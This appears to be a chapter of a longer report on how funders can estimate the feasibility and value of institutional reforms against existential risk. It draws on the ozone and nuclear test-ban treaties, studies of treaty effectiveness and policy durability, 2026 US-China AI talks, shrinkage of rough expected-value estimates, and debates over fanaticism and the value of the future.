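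The Montreal Protocol is a better example, because it turned a weak agreement on the ozone layer into a strong one within seven years. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to little more than research and cooperation. The protocol followed in 1987 and required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the century. In 1990 its members agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996.

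Several things made this easier. Chemical companies were developing substitutes that they could sell. A fund helped poorer countries pay for the change, and limits on trade with non-members gave countries a reason to join. Members could also tighten the existing controls without negotiating a new treaty each time. Most importantly for the comparison with AI, the benefit to the ozone layer was roughly proportional to the amount of CFCs kept out of the atmosphere, so the agreement was useful long before it was complete.

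Nuclear test bans were less successful. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal, and both superpowers conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. A 1974 treaty limited the size of underground explosions, but took 16 years to enter into force. Governments agreed on a complete ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

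Even so, the complete ban has had some effect. Its global network of monitoring stations operates anyway, and in the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, only North Korea is known to have tested any. The test bans eventually led to better verification and a strong norm against testing, but it took 33 years to get from the first treaty to the text of a complete ban.

Supporters of ambitious measures can instead take the delay as evidence that a weak agreement reduces demand for a strong one. Radioactive fallout had turned the public against nuclear tests, and the 1963 treaty removed most of that fallout, so politicians had less reason to ban the remaining tests. After a weak agreement, leaders can also claim to have solved the problem, campaigners can move on, and governments that have just made one concession can refuse to consider another.

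The 1963 treaty is not clear proof of this. Negotiators first tried for a complete ban, but failed because they couldn't agree on inspections. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, while the Soviets offered three. If a complete ban was impossible anyway, negotiators lost nothing by settling for the partial treaty, which spared people a lot of fallout.

The value of a weak treaty can depend largely on how it affects the chance of a stronger one. Suppose a strong treaty would lower existential risk by one in 1,000 and has a 5% chance of adoption, while a weak one would lower it by one in 100,000. If passing the weak treaty reduces the strong one's chance to 4%, the loss exactly cancels the weak treaty's direct benefit. If it reduces the chance to 3%, the weak treaty does more harm than good. If it raises the chance to 7%, two-thirds of the weak treaty's value comes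 from making the strong one more likely. Few people could say with confidence which of these cases is closest to the truth for a particular treaty.

Lack of time is a separate reason to skip the small steps. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against starting with measures that let AI research continue for now. It argues that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. It also argues that small steps would take too long, which could be true even if each step made the next more likely. The IAEA opened 11 years after Baruch's speech, and even the Montreal Protocol took five years to move from halving CFCs to setting the 1996 deadline.

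The ozone and test-ban treaties suggest that a first step is more promising if members can tighten it easily, if it creates inspection methods that a stronger treaty would need, and if it leaves the most alarming part of the problem visible. MIRI's early measures do well on some of these criteria. A reliable count of AI chips would still be useful if leaders suddenly decided they wanted a full treaty. A promise not to attack power grids would give inspectors nothing to build on, though it might be easier to get for that reason.

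## Estimating the chance that a political change happens

A treaty with a 5% chance of adoption is ten times as likely to pass as one with a 0.5% chance, but most people would call both unlikely. To tell such cases apart, a funder needs a clear idea of what "feasible" means and some record of how often similar reforms have succeeded and similar forecasts have proved correct.

### What makes a reform feasible

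In *Political Feasibility*, the philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from the rough idea that something is feasible if people could bring it about. They distinguish hard constraints, which make an outcome impossible, from soft constraints, which only make it less likely. Some hard constraints are permanent, such as the laws of logic and physics, and others are temporary, such as the number of workers available for a building project. Soft constraints include the economic system, existing institutions, culture and other people's unwillingness to help.

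Hard constraints rule out very few institutional reforms. A law giving every citizen more than the average income would fail because it is mathematically impossible, but nothing in logic or physics stops the world's governments from disarming tomorrow. Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, therefore thinks that a yes-or-no test is nearly useless in politics, and prefers to ask how feasible something is:

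> feasibility of an outcome = probability of the outcome, given the best action open to the agent

The "best action" matters because a poor attempt is weak evidence of what is possible. Whether someone can break a window depends on what happens if they throw a brick at it, not if they stare at it. The agent can be a person or an organised group. For example, a fruit-pickers' union can harvest a vineyard's grapes before they rot, which is more than one picker could do alone.

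The formula assumes that the agent tries. Lawford-Smith doesn't want people to escape a duty just because they are unlikely to perform it, so only other people's reluctance counts as an obstacle. Feasibility therefore depends on who is acting. It is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave, but much less feasible for Australia to take them in while he refuses. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, makes a similar point about healthcare reform in the United States. A senator can help pass a bill by voting for it, while campaigners have to spend months persuading senators.

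Some of the disagreement about ambitious treaties comes from using "feasible" in different senses. Supporters who call a treaty feasible often mean that a few powerful governments could make it happen if they chose to, while sceptics who call it infeasible mean that those governments won't choose to. Both can be right, but a foundation needs to know what would happen if it did its best, counting the governments' reluctance as an obstacle.

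David Wiens, another philosopher, objects to the division between hard and soft constraints. Money, time and political will are finite, so even soft constraints are subject to hard limits, and two reforms that are feasible separately may not be feasible together. Silva replies that it makes sense to assess one reform first and consider combinations afterwards. That seems reasonable, but a funder with several projects needs the second stage too. If a parliament has time for only one bill on future generations, three campaigns for different bills compete with one another.

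Lawford-Smith also asks whether an arrangement would last once people had reached it. Israel's post of commissioner for future generations, for example, did not last. Feasibility can also change over time. Someone who speaks no Portuguese today can enrol in a class and speak it in a few years. Similarly, a government that has no means of inspecting foreign laboratories could train inspectors, which would make a treaty that depends on inspection more feasible.

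### Multiplying the steps

One way to estimate feasibility is to list everything that has to happen and multiply the chances. The table does this for an imaginary national law that requires companies selling made-to-order DNA to check their orders for dangerous sequences. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | What has to happen | Chance, if the earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Ministers take up the proposal | 40% |
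| Adoption | Parliament passes it | 50% |
| Implementation | A regulator gets the staff and money to run it | 80% |
| Compliance | Companies obey | 75% |
| Survival | Later governments keep it for 20 years | 60% |

The chance that all five steps succeed is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.6, or about 7%, even though each step has at least a 40% chance and three are more likely than not to succeed. Five steps at 50% each would give about 3%, and five at 70% about 17%. Even at 90% each, the chance would be 59%.

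Small errors in the estimates for each step also compound. If each of five steps has a 60% chance and the estimator puts each at 50%, the overall estimate is 3% when it should be 8%. The estimator has to avoid counting a step twice. Implementation and compliance can be counted either in the chance of success or in the average fall in risk after adoption, but counting them in both will make the reform look much worse than it is.

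Multiplying the chances of each step can make almost any political change look nearly impossible. Five steps with a 70% chance each give a total of 17%. If someone splits each step into two and still gives every step 70%, the total falls to 3%, even though they have learned nothing new. The smaller steps should each get a higher chance, but people may not raise it enough.

A related mistake is to treat linked steps as independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the leading powers come to want a certain treaty. If they do, each of the five steps has a 90% chance, and if they don't, each has a 10% chance. Someone who judged each step separately would give it a 50% chance and multiply to get 3% for all five. The right answer is about 30%, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. If the first step is getting a reluctant government to put the treaty on its agenda, success would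 be strong evidence that the government had changed its mind, so the estimate for the second step should rise from 50% to 82%.

The chain also describes only one route. Governments might limit a dangerous technology through a UN treaty, a deal between two leaders, a national law that others copy, or an industry standard that insurers require. If five such routes each had an independent 3% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 14%. A funder paying for one campaign should still use that campaign's figure. But a researcher who calls international control infeasible because the UN route looks blocked is ignoring the other routes.

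### What treaties have achieved

Past cases can help check these guesses. The broadest evidence on treaties comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, over ten years the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. About 82 of these were detailed enough for the team to combine their results, according to researcher Mathieu Poirier's interview in Nautilus, *Do International Treaties Work?* The analysis covered 53 treaties.

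The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and migration, so the team converted the results to a common statistical scale. Trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects their members wanted. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no statistically significant effect in the intended direction, and a few may have done harm. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour and worse human rights practices. They suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit, since they face few consequences for breaking them.

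This is evidence against assuming that a signed treaty will mostly work. But an effect that researchers couldn't detect may still exist, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties have not been studied rigorously enough. The common scale mixes the size of an effect with how precisely researchers measured it, so a funder can't use it to estimate how much good a typical treaty does. An average can also hide successes such as the Montreal Protocol. As with any institution, a fall in existential risk would not show up in data like these.

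The comparisons between treaties may be more useful. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature associated with better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated by small groups of countries also tended to do better, and Poirier told Nautilus that fewer than about five seemed to work best. A UN declaration on future generations has neither advantage. A treaty that began with the United States and China and allowed sanctions would have both, though other countries would still have to join later.

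Governments may accept sanctions mainly where they already intend to comply, so adding sanctions to another treaty might not help as much as the study suggests. Sanctions could also make the treaty harder to pass. For example, a treaty without sanctions might have a 20% chance of adoption and a 10% chance of working if adopted, which gives a 2% chance overall. With sanctions, the chances might be 5% and 50%, or 2.5% overall. The overall chances are nearly equal, which a funder would miss by considering only adoption or only effectiveness.

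Studies that assessed a treaty at signing found larger effects than those that assessed it after ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiations may change how governments behave. If so, a treaty could do some good without ever entering into force, as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty seems to have done. But the same pattern would appear if governments made an effort while the treaty had international attention and then lost interest. In that case, a funder should expect compliance to decline over time.

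### How long policies last

Evidence on national and local laws is more encouraging. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 policies put to US state referendums since 1900 that came within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A policy that gets 50.5% of the vote is probably much like one that gets 49.5%, so any large difference in what happens afterwards is likely due to whether the policy passed. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

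A century later, just under 80% of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had barely failed. Winning the vote therefore still made a difference of about 40 percentage points. Many of the failed policies passed in the years or decades after the vote, but after that, the gap no longer closed quickly. The pattern was similar across topics and for policies favoured by the left or the right.

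Charities have often assumed that passing a law brings it forward by about five years. If passing it makes it at least 40 percentage points more likely to be in force throughout the first century, it will be in force for at least 40 more years of that century on average. Freitas-Groff thinks the full figure is probably at least 100 years, but that depends on what happens after the period he could observe. A funder who replaced five years with 40 would multiply the estimated value of a lasting reform by eight.

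He found no sign that laws last because voters come to like them. The best-fitting explanation is that people stop paying attention after the vote. Policies are somewhat less persistent if they stay in the news or if politicians can adjust them by degrees. For example, a rejected tax may return at a lower rate. Popular policies are also more likely to pass later without help. For those with more than 55% support, he estimates that the effect of passing, measured 100 years later, is about a quarter smaller.

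These results apply better to a specific rule, such as a ban on certain experiments, than to a new office. Israel's commissioner had a budget that opponents could attack every year and a role that brought it into conflict with ministers. A treaty is different again, because any member can leave. A law can also stay in force after it stops being useful. A rule that limits one dangerous technique could remain law for a century after researchers had moved to another, so how long a reform matters may depend more on the technology than on the politics.

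### How well forecasters do

A funder can't work out from a record of past policies how likely a particular campaign is to succeed, so someone has to judge it. The best available evidence on funders' judgement is Open Philanthropy's review of its own grant forecasts, written by Prieto. The forecasts were fairly well calibrated. Prieto also measured how well they separated likely events from unlikely ones. This matters because someone who gives every event a 50% chance will be perfectly calibrated if half of them happen, but will be no help in choosing between grants.

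The Brier score measures both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217, only slightly better than always saying 50%. Its score for telling likely and unlikely events apart was 0.037 out of a possible 0.25.

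Prieto's explanation is that staff produced most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes, and that doing much better would require gathering information about each question. A funder choosing between a few large political campaigns could do that. GiveWell reached a similar view when it reviewed 198 of its own grant forecasts from 2021 to 2023. It thought that its score was reasonable but that it still had a lot of work to do.

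Open Philanthropy's forecasts below 10% are the most similar to forecasts of unlikely political changes. Staff had given the 44 scored forecasts in this group an average chance of 6%, and five of them (11%) came true. That difference could easily be luck. But even perfect results would not have shown that anyone could tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, because the most likely number of events to happen out of 44 is zero in both cases. A funder would need hundreds of scored forecasts to see the difference, and very few people will ever run that many treaty campaigns.

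The problem is worse for changes further in the future. About half of Open Philanthropy's forecasts covered two years or less, and only 13% covered four years or more. The longer ones were about as accurate as the rest, perhaps because staff made long-range forecasts only when the question seemed easy. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found it difficult to learn much from past forecasts of events ten or more years away. Many were too vague for anyone to say whether they had come true.

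A careful funder can probably tell a reform with a 50% chance of happening from one with a 5% chance. Nobody has shown that funders can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, although the choice between a modest reform and an ambitious treaty may depend on that difference.

### Policy windows

Feasibility can also change quickly. The political scientist John Kingdon explained why in a 1984 book based on 247 interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three mostly separate streams. In the first, people come to see a situation as a problem. In the second, specialists develop solutions, often for years before anyone in power is interested. The third is politics, including elections and changes in the public mood. A reform can pass when all three come together, a moment Kingdon called a policy window.

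Some windows are predictable, such as the expiry of a law that a legislature has to renew, while others follow a disaster. Windows usually close soon, because attention moves on or politicians feel they have done enough. They can also close before much has changed. After COVID-19, for example, most of the US pandemic plan went unfunded. Kingdon thought that policy entrepreneurs, people with a solution ready and the patience to wait, had the best chance of using a window.

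Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue of blinding laser weapons in 1986, but made little progress for years. In September 1995 the United States, which had been developing laser weapons, announced that it would not use lasers designed to blind people permanently. Governments adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons the following month, and it entered into force in July 1998, 12 years after the first proposal. In 1986, estimates of a 2% chance within five years and a 50% chance within 15 years could both have been accurate.

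The chance that a window will open later strengthens the case for funding work in a quiet period. Suppose that a window for a pandemic treaty has a 5% chance of opening each year, and that a tested draft would raise the chance of adoption during the window from 10% to 15%. Over ten years, the window has a 40% chance of opening, so the draft adds two percentage points to the chance of a treaty. If drafting takes two years and the window lasts six months, a draft started when the window opens will be finished too late. A funder who considered only whether the treaty could pass this year would see almost no reason to fund the draft.

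### The politics of AI in 2026

AI policy moved unusually fast in 2026. When MIRI's researchers published their draft treaty in 2025, they accepted that governments lacked the political will for it. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted AI companies to embed outside evaluators, the industry to coordinate its pace, and governments to cooperate internationally. Sam Altman, the head of its rival OpenAI, said he agreed. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators, which it could do alone.

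Later that month, President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington and agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the talks would take place by November. Stan (2026) explained in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the two countries also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

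The talks continued after the summit. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they would move forward at a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. The presidents were likely to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

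These are real changes in what powerful people will say and discuss, but none of them restricts what anyone may build. The White House accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A warning channel lets each government tell the other about an accident, but it doesn't require either to prevent one. Bessent stressed that the two countries would keep competing. Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His reluctance is a large obstacle to any treaty that needs his signature, though it may matter less to one that could wait for his successor.

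AI risk has reached the agenda in both countries, which is one step in the chain, but a binding limit has not come close to adoption. When a necessary step happens, the chance of the whole chain doubles if that step had a 50% chance and rises tenfold if it had a 10% chance, even when the steps are linked. Someone who already expected the two governments to start talking should therefore raise their estimate of a treaty much less than someone who had thought talks almost impossible. The increase should also be smaller if a treaty could have come about without these talks, because they were then not a necessary step.

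A funder who had rejected AI treaty work in 2025 as hopeless had good reason to reconsider it by the end of 2026. The work may still have been unlikely to succeed, and the money might have added less than before, because governments and companies were now paying attention and would do some of the work themselves.

### What a usable estimate should state

"An AI treaty is infeasible" gives a funder almost nothing to work with. It doesn't say who would be trying, by when, or what would count as a treaty. A better estimate might read: "If the foundation gives this group $500,000 in 2027, the chance that the United States and China ratify an agreement requiring them to report large AI training runs by the end of 2032 rises from 2% to 2.2%." The numbers may be wrong, but other people can now argue with them. The statement contains four things:

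- **The actor.** The estimate is for this foundation and this group, and the governments' reluctance counts against them.
- **The date.** Without one, nobody can ever score the forecast as false, and a reform that needs 12 years will look the same as one that needs two.
- **The form of adoption.** Ratification is a much higher bar than a joint statement, and someone who promises the first shouldn't get credit for the second.
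- **The chance with and without the grant.** The difference between them is what the money buys.

The estimate should also specify how long the agreement has to last, and the foundation should revisit it after an election, a disaster or a summit. It helps to write down in advance which events would change the estimate and by roughly how much. Otherwise, supporters and sceptics can each interpret any speech or agreement as support for what they already believed.

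The grant's effect on the chance of success is the hardest part to check. Telling a 2% success rate from a 2.2% one would take tens of thousands of similar campaigns with the grant and as many without it, so evidence for such a small difference has to come from the details of the plan. For instance, the group might know which officials are writing the negotiating position and have a verification method that those officials have asked for and nobody else is developing. An outsider can check these claims, but estimating from them that the grant adds 0.2 percentage points is still a guess.

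## Weak evidence, tiny chances and enormous stakes

The estimated value of a grant is the product of several guesses, and it can be enormous even when nobody has much confidence in any of them. Some funders use the estimate unadjusted. Others lower it because the evidence is weak, and how much they lower it can determine whether a research unit or a global treaty ranks higher.

### Why rough estimates need marking down

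Karnofsky argued in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) for discounting estimates according to how rough they are. He accepted expected value as a goal but objected to ranking options by rough estimates without this adjustment. Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. Going by the estimates alone, they should leave the child and fund the research.

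Restaurant reviews raise the same problem. Most people would trust a restaurant that averages 4.75 stars over 200 reviews more than a new one that averages 5 stars over three. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate dealt with this by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. That rule would give the older restaurant a score of 4.70 and the new one 3.97.

The site's average serves as a prior, meaning what someone would expect of an option before seeing any evidence about that option in particular. Statisticians call it shrinkage when they move an estimate towards the prior. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, worked out how far to move it in a note for GiveWell:

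> adjusted estimate = *w* × estimate + (1 − *w*) × prior average
>
> *w* = spread² ÷ (spread² + error²)

Here the spread is the standard deviation of the true values, and the error is the standard deviation of the mistakes in the estimate. The formula holds when both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. In Amodei's example, men's heights average 69 inches with a standard deviation of 3, and somebody measures two men by a method with an error of 30 inches, getting 100 inches for Allan and 20 for Bob. The formula gives 69.3 inches for Allan and 68.5 for Bob, because such inaccurate measurements should barely move our estimates from the average.

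Some analysts already suspected that their figures were too optimistic, and cut them to 10% or 20% of their original value. Karnofsky thought a flat cut was a poor substitute for adjusting each estimate separately, because the right cut depends on how rough the estimate is and how far it lies from the prior.

### The optimiser's curse

Comparing many proposals makes the problem worse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because choosing the highest estimate favors options whose value was overestimated. Suppose three options are all truly worth zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average.

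The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values get further apart. When they are one unit apart, the best option gets the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. At three units apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. An error in their original simulation gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, so the curse fades more slowly than they first reported.

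Picking the option with the highest estimate favours uncertain options. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice between 30 charities with the same range of true effects. Half had good evidence behind them, and the rest were speculative, with errors in their estimates four times as large. A donor who picked the highest estimate chose a speculative charity 93% of the time, and was usually wrong. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as this did. When shrinkage kept 80% of each well-evidenced estimate and 20% of each speculative one, the donor chose from the right group 75% of the time.

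Unlike the programmer of a simulation, who sets the spread of true effects, a real funder sees only estimates, which mix true differences with errors. A funder can also overcorrect. Estimates that share a mistake may all be wrong by the same amount, which leaves their order unchanged, and any checking that staff have already done will have removed some of the luck. GiveWell multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13, largely because it rests on a single experiment, but makes no explicit correction for the curse. titotal found hardly any discussion of the problem by other effective altruist groups, although some of them compare much more speculative work.

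### Two proposals compared

Suppose a funder measures proposals by how much they lower existential risk per dollar, and calls a typical proposal 1×. Errors in these estimates tend to multiply, so it is easier to work on a log₁₀ scale, where 1× is 0, 10× is 1 and 100× is 2. Assume the true values have a standard deviation of 0.5 on this scale, so about 95% of proposals fall between 0.1× and 10×. Analysts estimate proposal A at 10×, with an error of 0.25 on the log scale, and proposal B at 100×, with an error of 1.

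B's error isn't extreme. The Effective Institutions Project's estimates for reforming the FDA spanned a factor of more than 10,000. If that range covers 95% of the possibilities, the error is about 1 order of magnitude.

For A, *w* is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.0625), or 0.8. Its adjusted value on the log scale is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, or about 6.3×. For B, *w* is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1), or 0.2. Its adjusted value is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, or about 2.5×. B's estimated value was ten times A's before the adjustment and is less than half of A's after it.

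The means are higher than these medians, about 7.2× for A and 4.3× for B, because a proposal can turn out far better than its median but can't fall below zero on this scale. A funder who wants the highest expected value should compare the means, which still favor A, but by less.

The result depends heavily on the assumed spread of true values:

| Standard deviation of true values | Range that holds about 95% of proposals | A: median (mean) | B: median (mean) |
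|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.3× to 3× | 3.2× (3.4×) | 1.3× (1.5×) |
| 0.5 | 0.1× to 10× | 6.3× (7.2×) | 2.5× (4.3×) |
| 0.75 | 0.03× to 30× | 7.9× (9.2×) | 5.2× (13.6×) |
| 1 | 0.01× to 100× | 8.7× (10.2×) | 10× (38×) |

B ranks above A by the mean once the standard deviation exceeds about 0.65, and by the median once it exceeds about 0.94. Nobody has measured this standard deviation for institutional proposals, so two funders could reasonably rank A and B differently.

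A similar disagreement came up in the comments on Karnofsky's essay. David Barry took an estimate of $100 per life saved for treating a parasitic disease and assumed it described the best 5% of charities doing this work. If the middle 95% of those charities differed in cost by a factor of ten, the typical one would save a life for $260. If they differed by a factor of 10,000, the figure would be $4,500. Barry thought this assumption was the main point of disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, a group that encourages effective donations.

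The estimates also depend on the shape of the distribution, because a heavy-tailed one allows more extreme values than a normal one. Suppose that 95% of proposals have the original spread of 0.5 and the other 5% have a spread of 1.5. A's mean hardly changes, at about 7.5×. B's rises from 4.3× to about 16×, although its median is still below 3×. B has about an 8% chance of belonging to the group with the wider spread, and that possibility accounts for most of its expected value. This is the statistical form of the argument for hits-based giving.

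Studies of ordinary experiments support the view that the prior's shape matters. According to *On Post-Selection Inference in A/B Tests* (2019), the largest effects should be adjusted less when the prior has heavier tails. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) reports simulations in which the tails were so heavy that shrinking towards a normal prior did worse than leaving the results unadjusted. But experimenters can estimate the tails from many past tests, whereas a funder of treaties has no such record and could choose a heavy tail because it favours the project they already like.

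Better evidence would also help B. Karnofsky gave more weight to conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of analysis. If two independent analyses with the same margin of error both put B at 100×, its mean would rise to 7.2×, level with A. Four such analyses would raise it to about 14×. But four reports that all rely on one expert's guess about pandemic risk would count as little more than one.

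### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in which someone demands $10 and threatens to harm an unimaginably large number of people if refused. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if the number of victims is large enough, paying has the higher expected value in a simple calculation.

Karnofsky thought that shrinking estimates toward a prior solved this. Suppose the prior for an action's value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If somebody claims a value of *X*, with an error as large as *X*, the adjusted value is *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so the more extravagant claim deserves less attention.

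The philosopher Toby Ord replied that neither a normal nor a log-normal prior is correct in a case like this. The result also holds only if the error grows as fast as the claim. If proposal B's error stayed at 1 on the log scale, raising its estimate from 100× to 10,000× would raise its adjusted median from 2.5× to 6.3×, so shrinkage reduces the benefit of exaggeration but doesn't always remove it.

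Some philosophers would accept the conclusion and give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough gain. Others call this fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas show how hard it is to avoid in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years with a 99.9% chance of working, which seems a good trade. He then offers ten times as many years again for another small cut in the probability, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for an inconceivably long life, but it has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

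Every theory must get something wrong in this story. A "reckless" theory implies that the whole series of trades is worth making. A "timid" theory implies that some trade isn't worth making, even though it offers an arbitrarily large gain for a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that the reckless option is the least bad. People who reject it must turn down trades that look attractive, and may have to base their choices on remote events they can't affect. For example, if an extra happy life counts for less when there have already been many, a donor might need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were before choosing a grant.

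Bradley Monton (2019) argues for treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Otherwise, he warns, people can ruin themselves on gambles they will almost certainly lose. His rule fits common sense, but it requires a cut-off that is hard to justify, and it treats a probability just above the line very differently from one just below. Tarsney, in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), argues that nobody can fully satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism. He suggests that people who share them should sometimes have no preference between a safe option and a long shot. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), would stop using formal decision theory when the values become huge.

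Realistic institutional proposals rarely involve chances anywhere near as small as one in 10²¹. In the earlier examples, the research-unit grant lowered existential risk by one in five million, and the AI treaty campaign by one in 200,000. The Effective Institutions Project's figures implied a reduction of one in 120,000 for each $1 million. People wear seat belts on short drives to guard against accidents about as unlikely as these.

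All three proposals would pass a cut-off of one in a billion, but none would pass a cut-off of one in 100,000. The stricter cut-off has an odd result when many people contribute. If a thousand funders each lowered the risk by one in 200,000, together they would lower it by half a percentage point, yet under that cut-off each of them should stop.

For most institutional proposals, weak evidence is a bigger problem than small probability. A chance of one in 200,000 would be worth acting on if anyone knew it wasn't really one in 200 million. Fanaticism becomes a practical worry when someone multiplies the chance by trillions of future lives, because stakes that large can make even one in 200 million seem worth acting on.

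### How much future there is to save

David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the stakes may be far smaller than people assume. He accepts expected value and lets future people count fully, but argues against combining the popular beliefs that existential risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable.

He starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives it, so the expected value of the future is:

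> *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

The future is worth four centuries like this one if existential risk is 20% per century, and 999 if it is 0.1%.

Suppose a policy cuts this century's risk *r* by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r* for everything after it, or *v* ÷ *r* in total. Multiplying *fr* by *v* ÷ *r* gives *fv*, so halving the risk is worth half the value of one century whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%. A higher starting risk means the policy removes more risk, but it also makes survival worth proportionally less.

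A fixed reduction in risk is worth even less when risk is high. Lowering this century's risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005*v* if the usual risk is 20%, and 0.5*v* if it is 0.2%. The value also stays well below the astronomical figures if later centuries are worth more than this one. If the value of each century grew with the square of the number of centuries from now, a 10% cut in a risk of 20% would still be worth only 4.5*v*.

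In the formula for a grant, the value of avoiding the catastrophe is therefore *v* ÷ *r*. At 20% risk, that is five centuries' worth. If a century holds ten billion lifetimes, the research-unit grant's one-in-five-million chance would still be worth 10,000 lifetimes. Whether this beats malaria nets would depend on the grant's price and on how much of that chance is left after shrinkage.

### Why durability matters

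A reform that lasts can escape the limit of *fv*. If it cuts the risk by a fraction *f* in every century, it adds:

> *f* ÷ (1 − *f*) × *v* ÷ *r*

At a risk of 20%, halving the risk for one century adds 0.5*v*. Halving it forever raises the value of the future from 4*v* to 9*v*, a gain of 5*v*, which is ten times as much. A temporary reform can still achieve much of this gain. Halving the risk for two centuries adds 0.95*v*, for five centuries about 2*v*, and for ten centuries about 3.3*v*.

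This gives a funder a strong reason to ask how long an institution will last. Some laws have already lasted a century. Thorstad accepts that international institutions might stand for several centuries, but doesn't think this restores astronomical value. In his model, even removing all risk for *N* centuries adds only *N* times *v*. Removing all risk for five centuries would be worth the same as halving it for ever.

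Thorstad thinks the best reply is that risk may be high now but fall sharply later. Carl Sagan called the dangerous stage the "time of perils". If humanity gets through it, a very long future may follow, so surviving the present century becomes worth much more. The table gives Thorstad's values for a 10% cut in this century's risk, assuming a 20% risk in each perilous century.

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 20 centuries |
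|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 0.4*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 3*v* |

In the simple model, the same cut is worth 0.1*v*. The perils have to be short and be followed by great safety. Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend, but a long life if they survive, has good reason to spend heavily on staying alive. If the danger lasted all year, they would almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time they had.

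Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall this far. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail on how wisdom would cut the risk so steeply. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues more precisely that richer societies gain less from extra consumption and so spend more on safety. Thorstad answers that the worst risks come from new technology, not consumption, and that safety research can itself be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could also be used to send one towards Earth.

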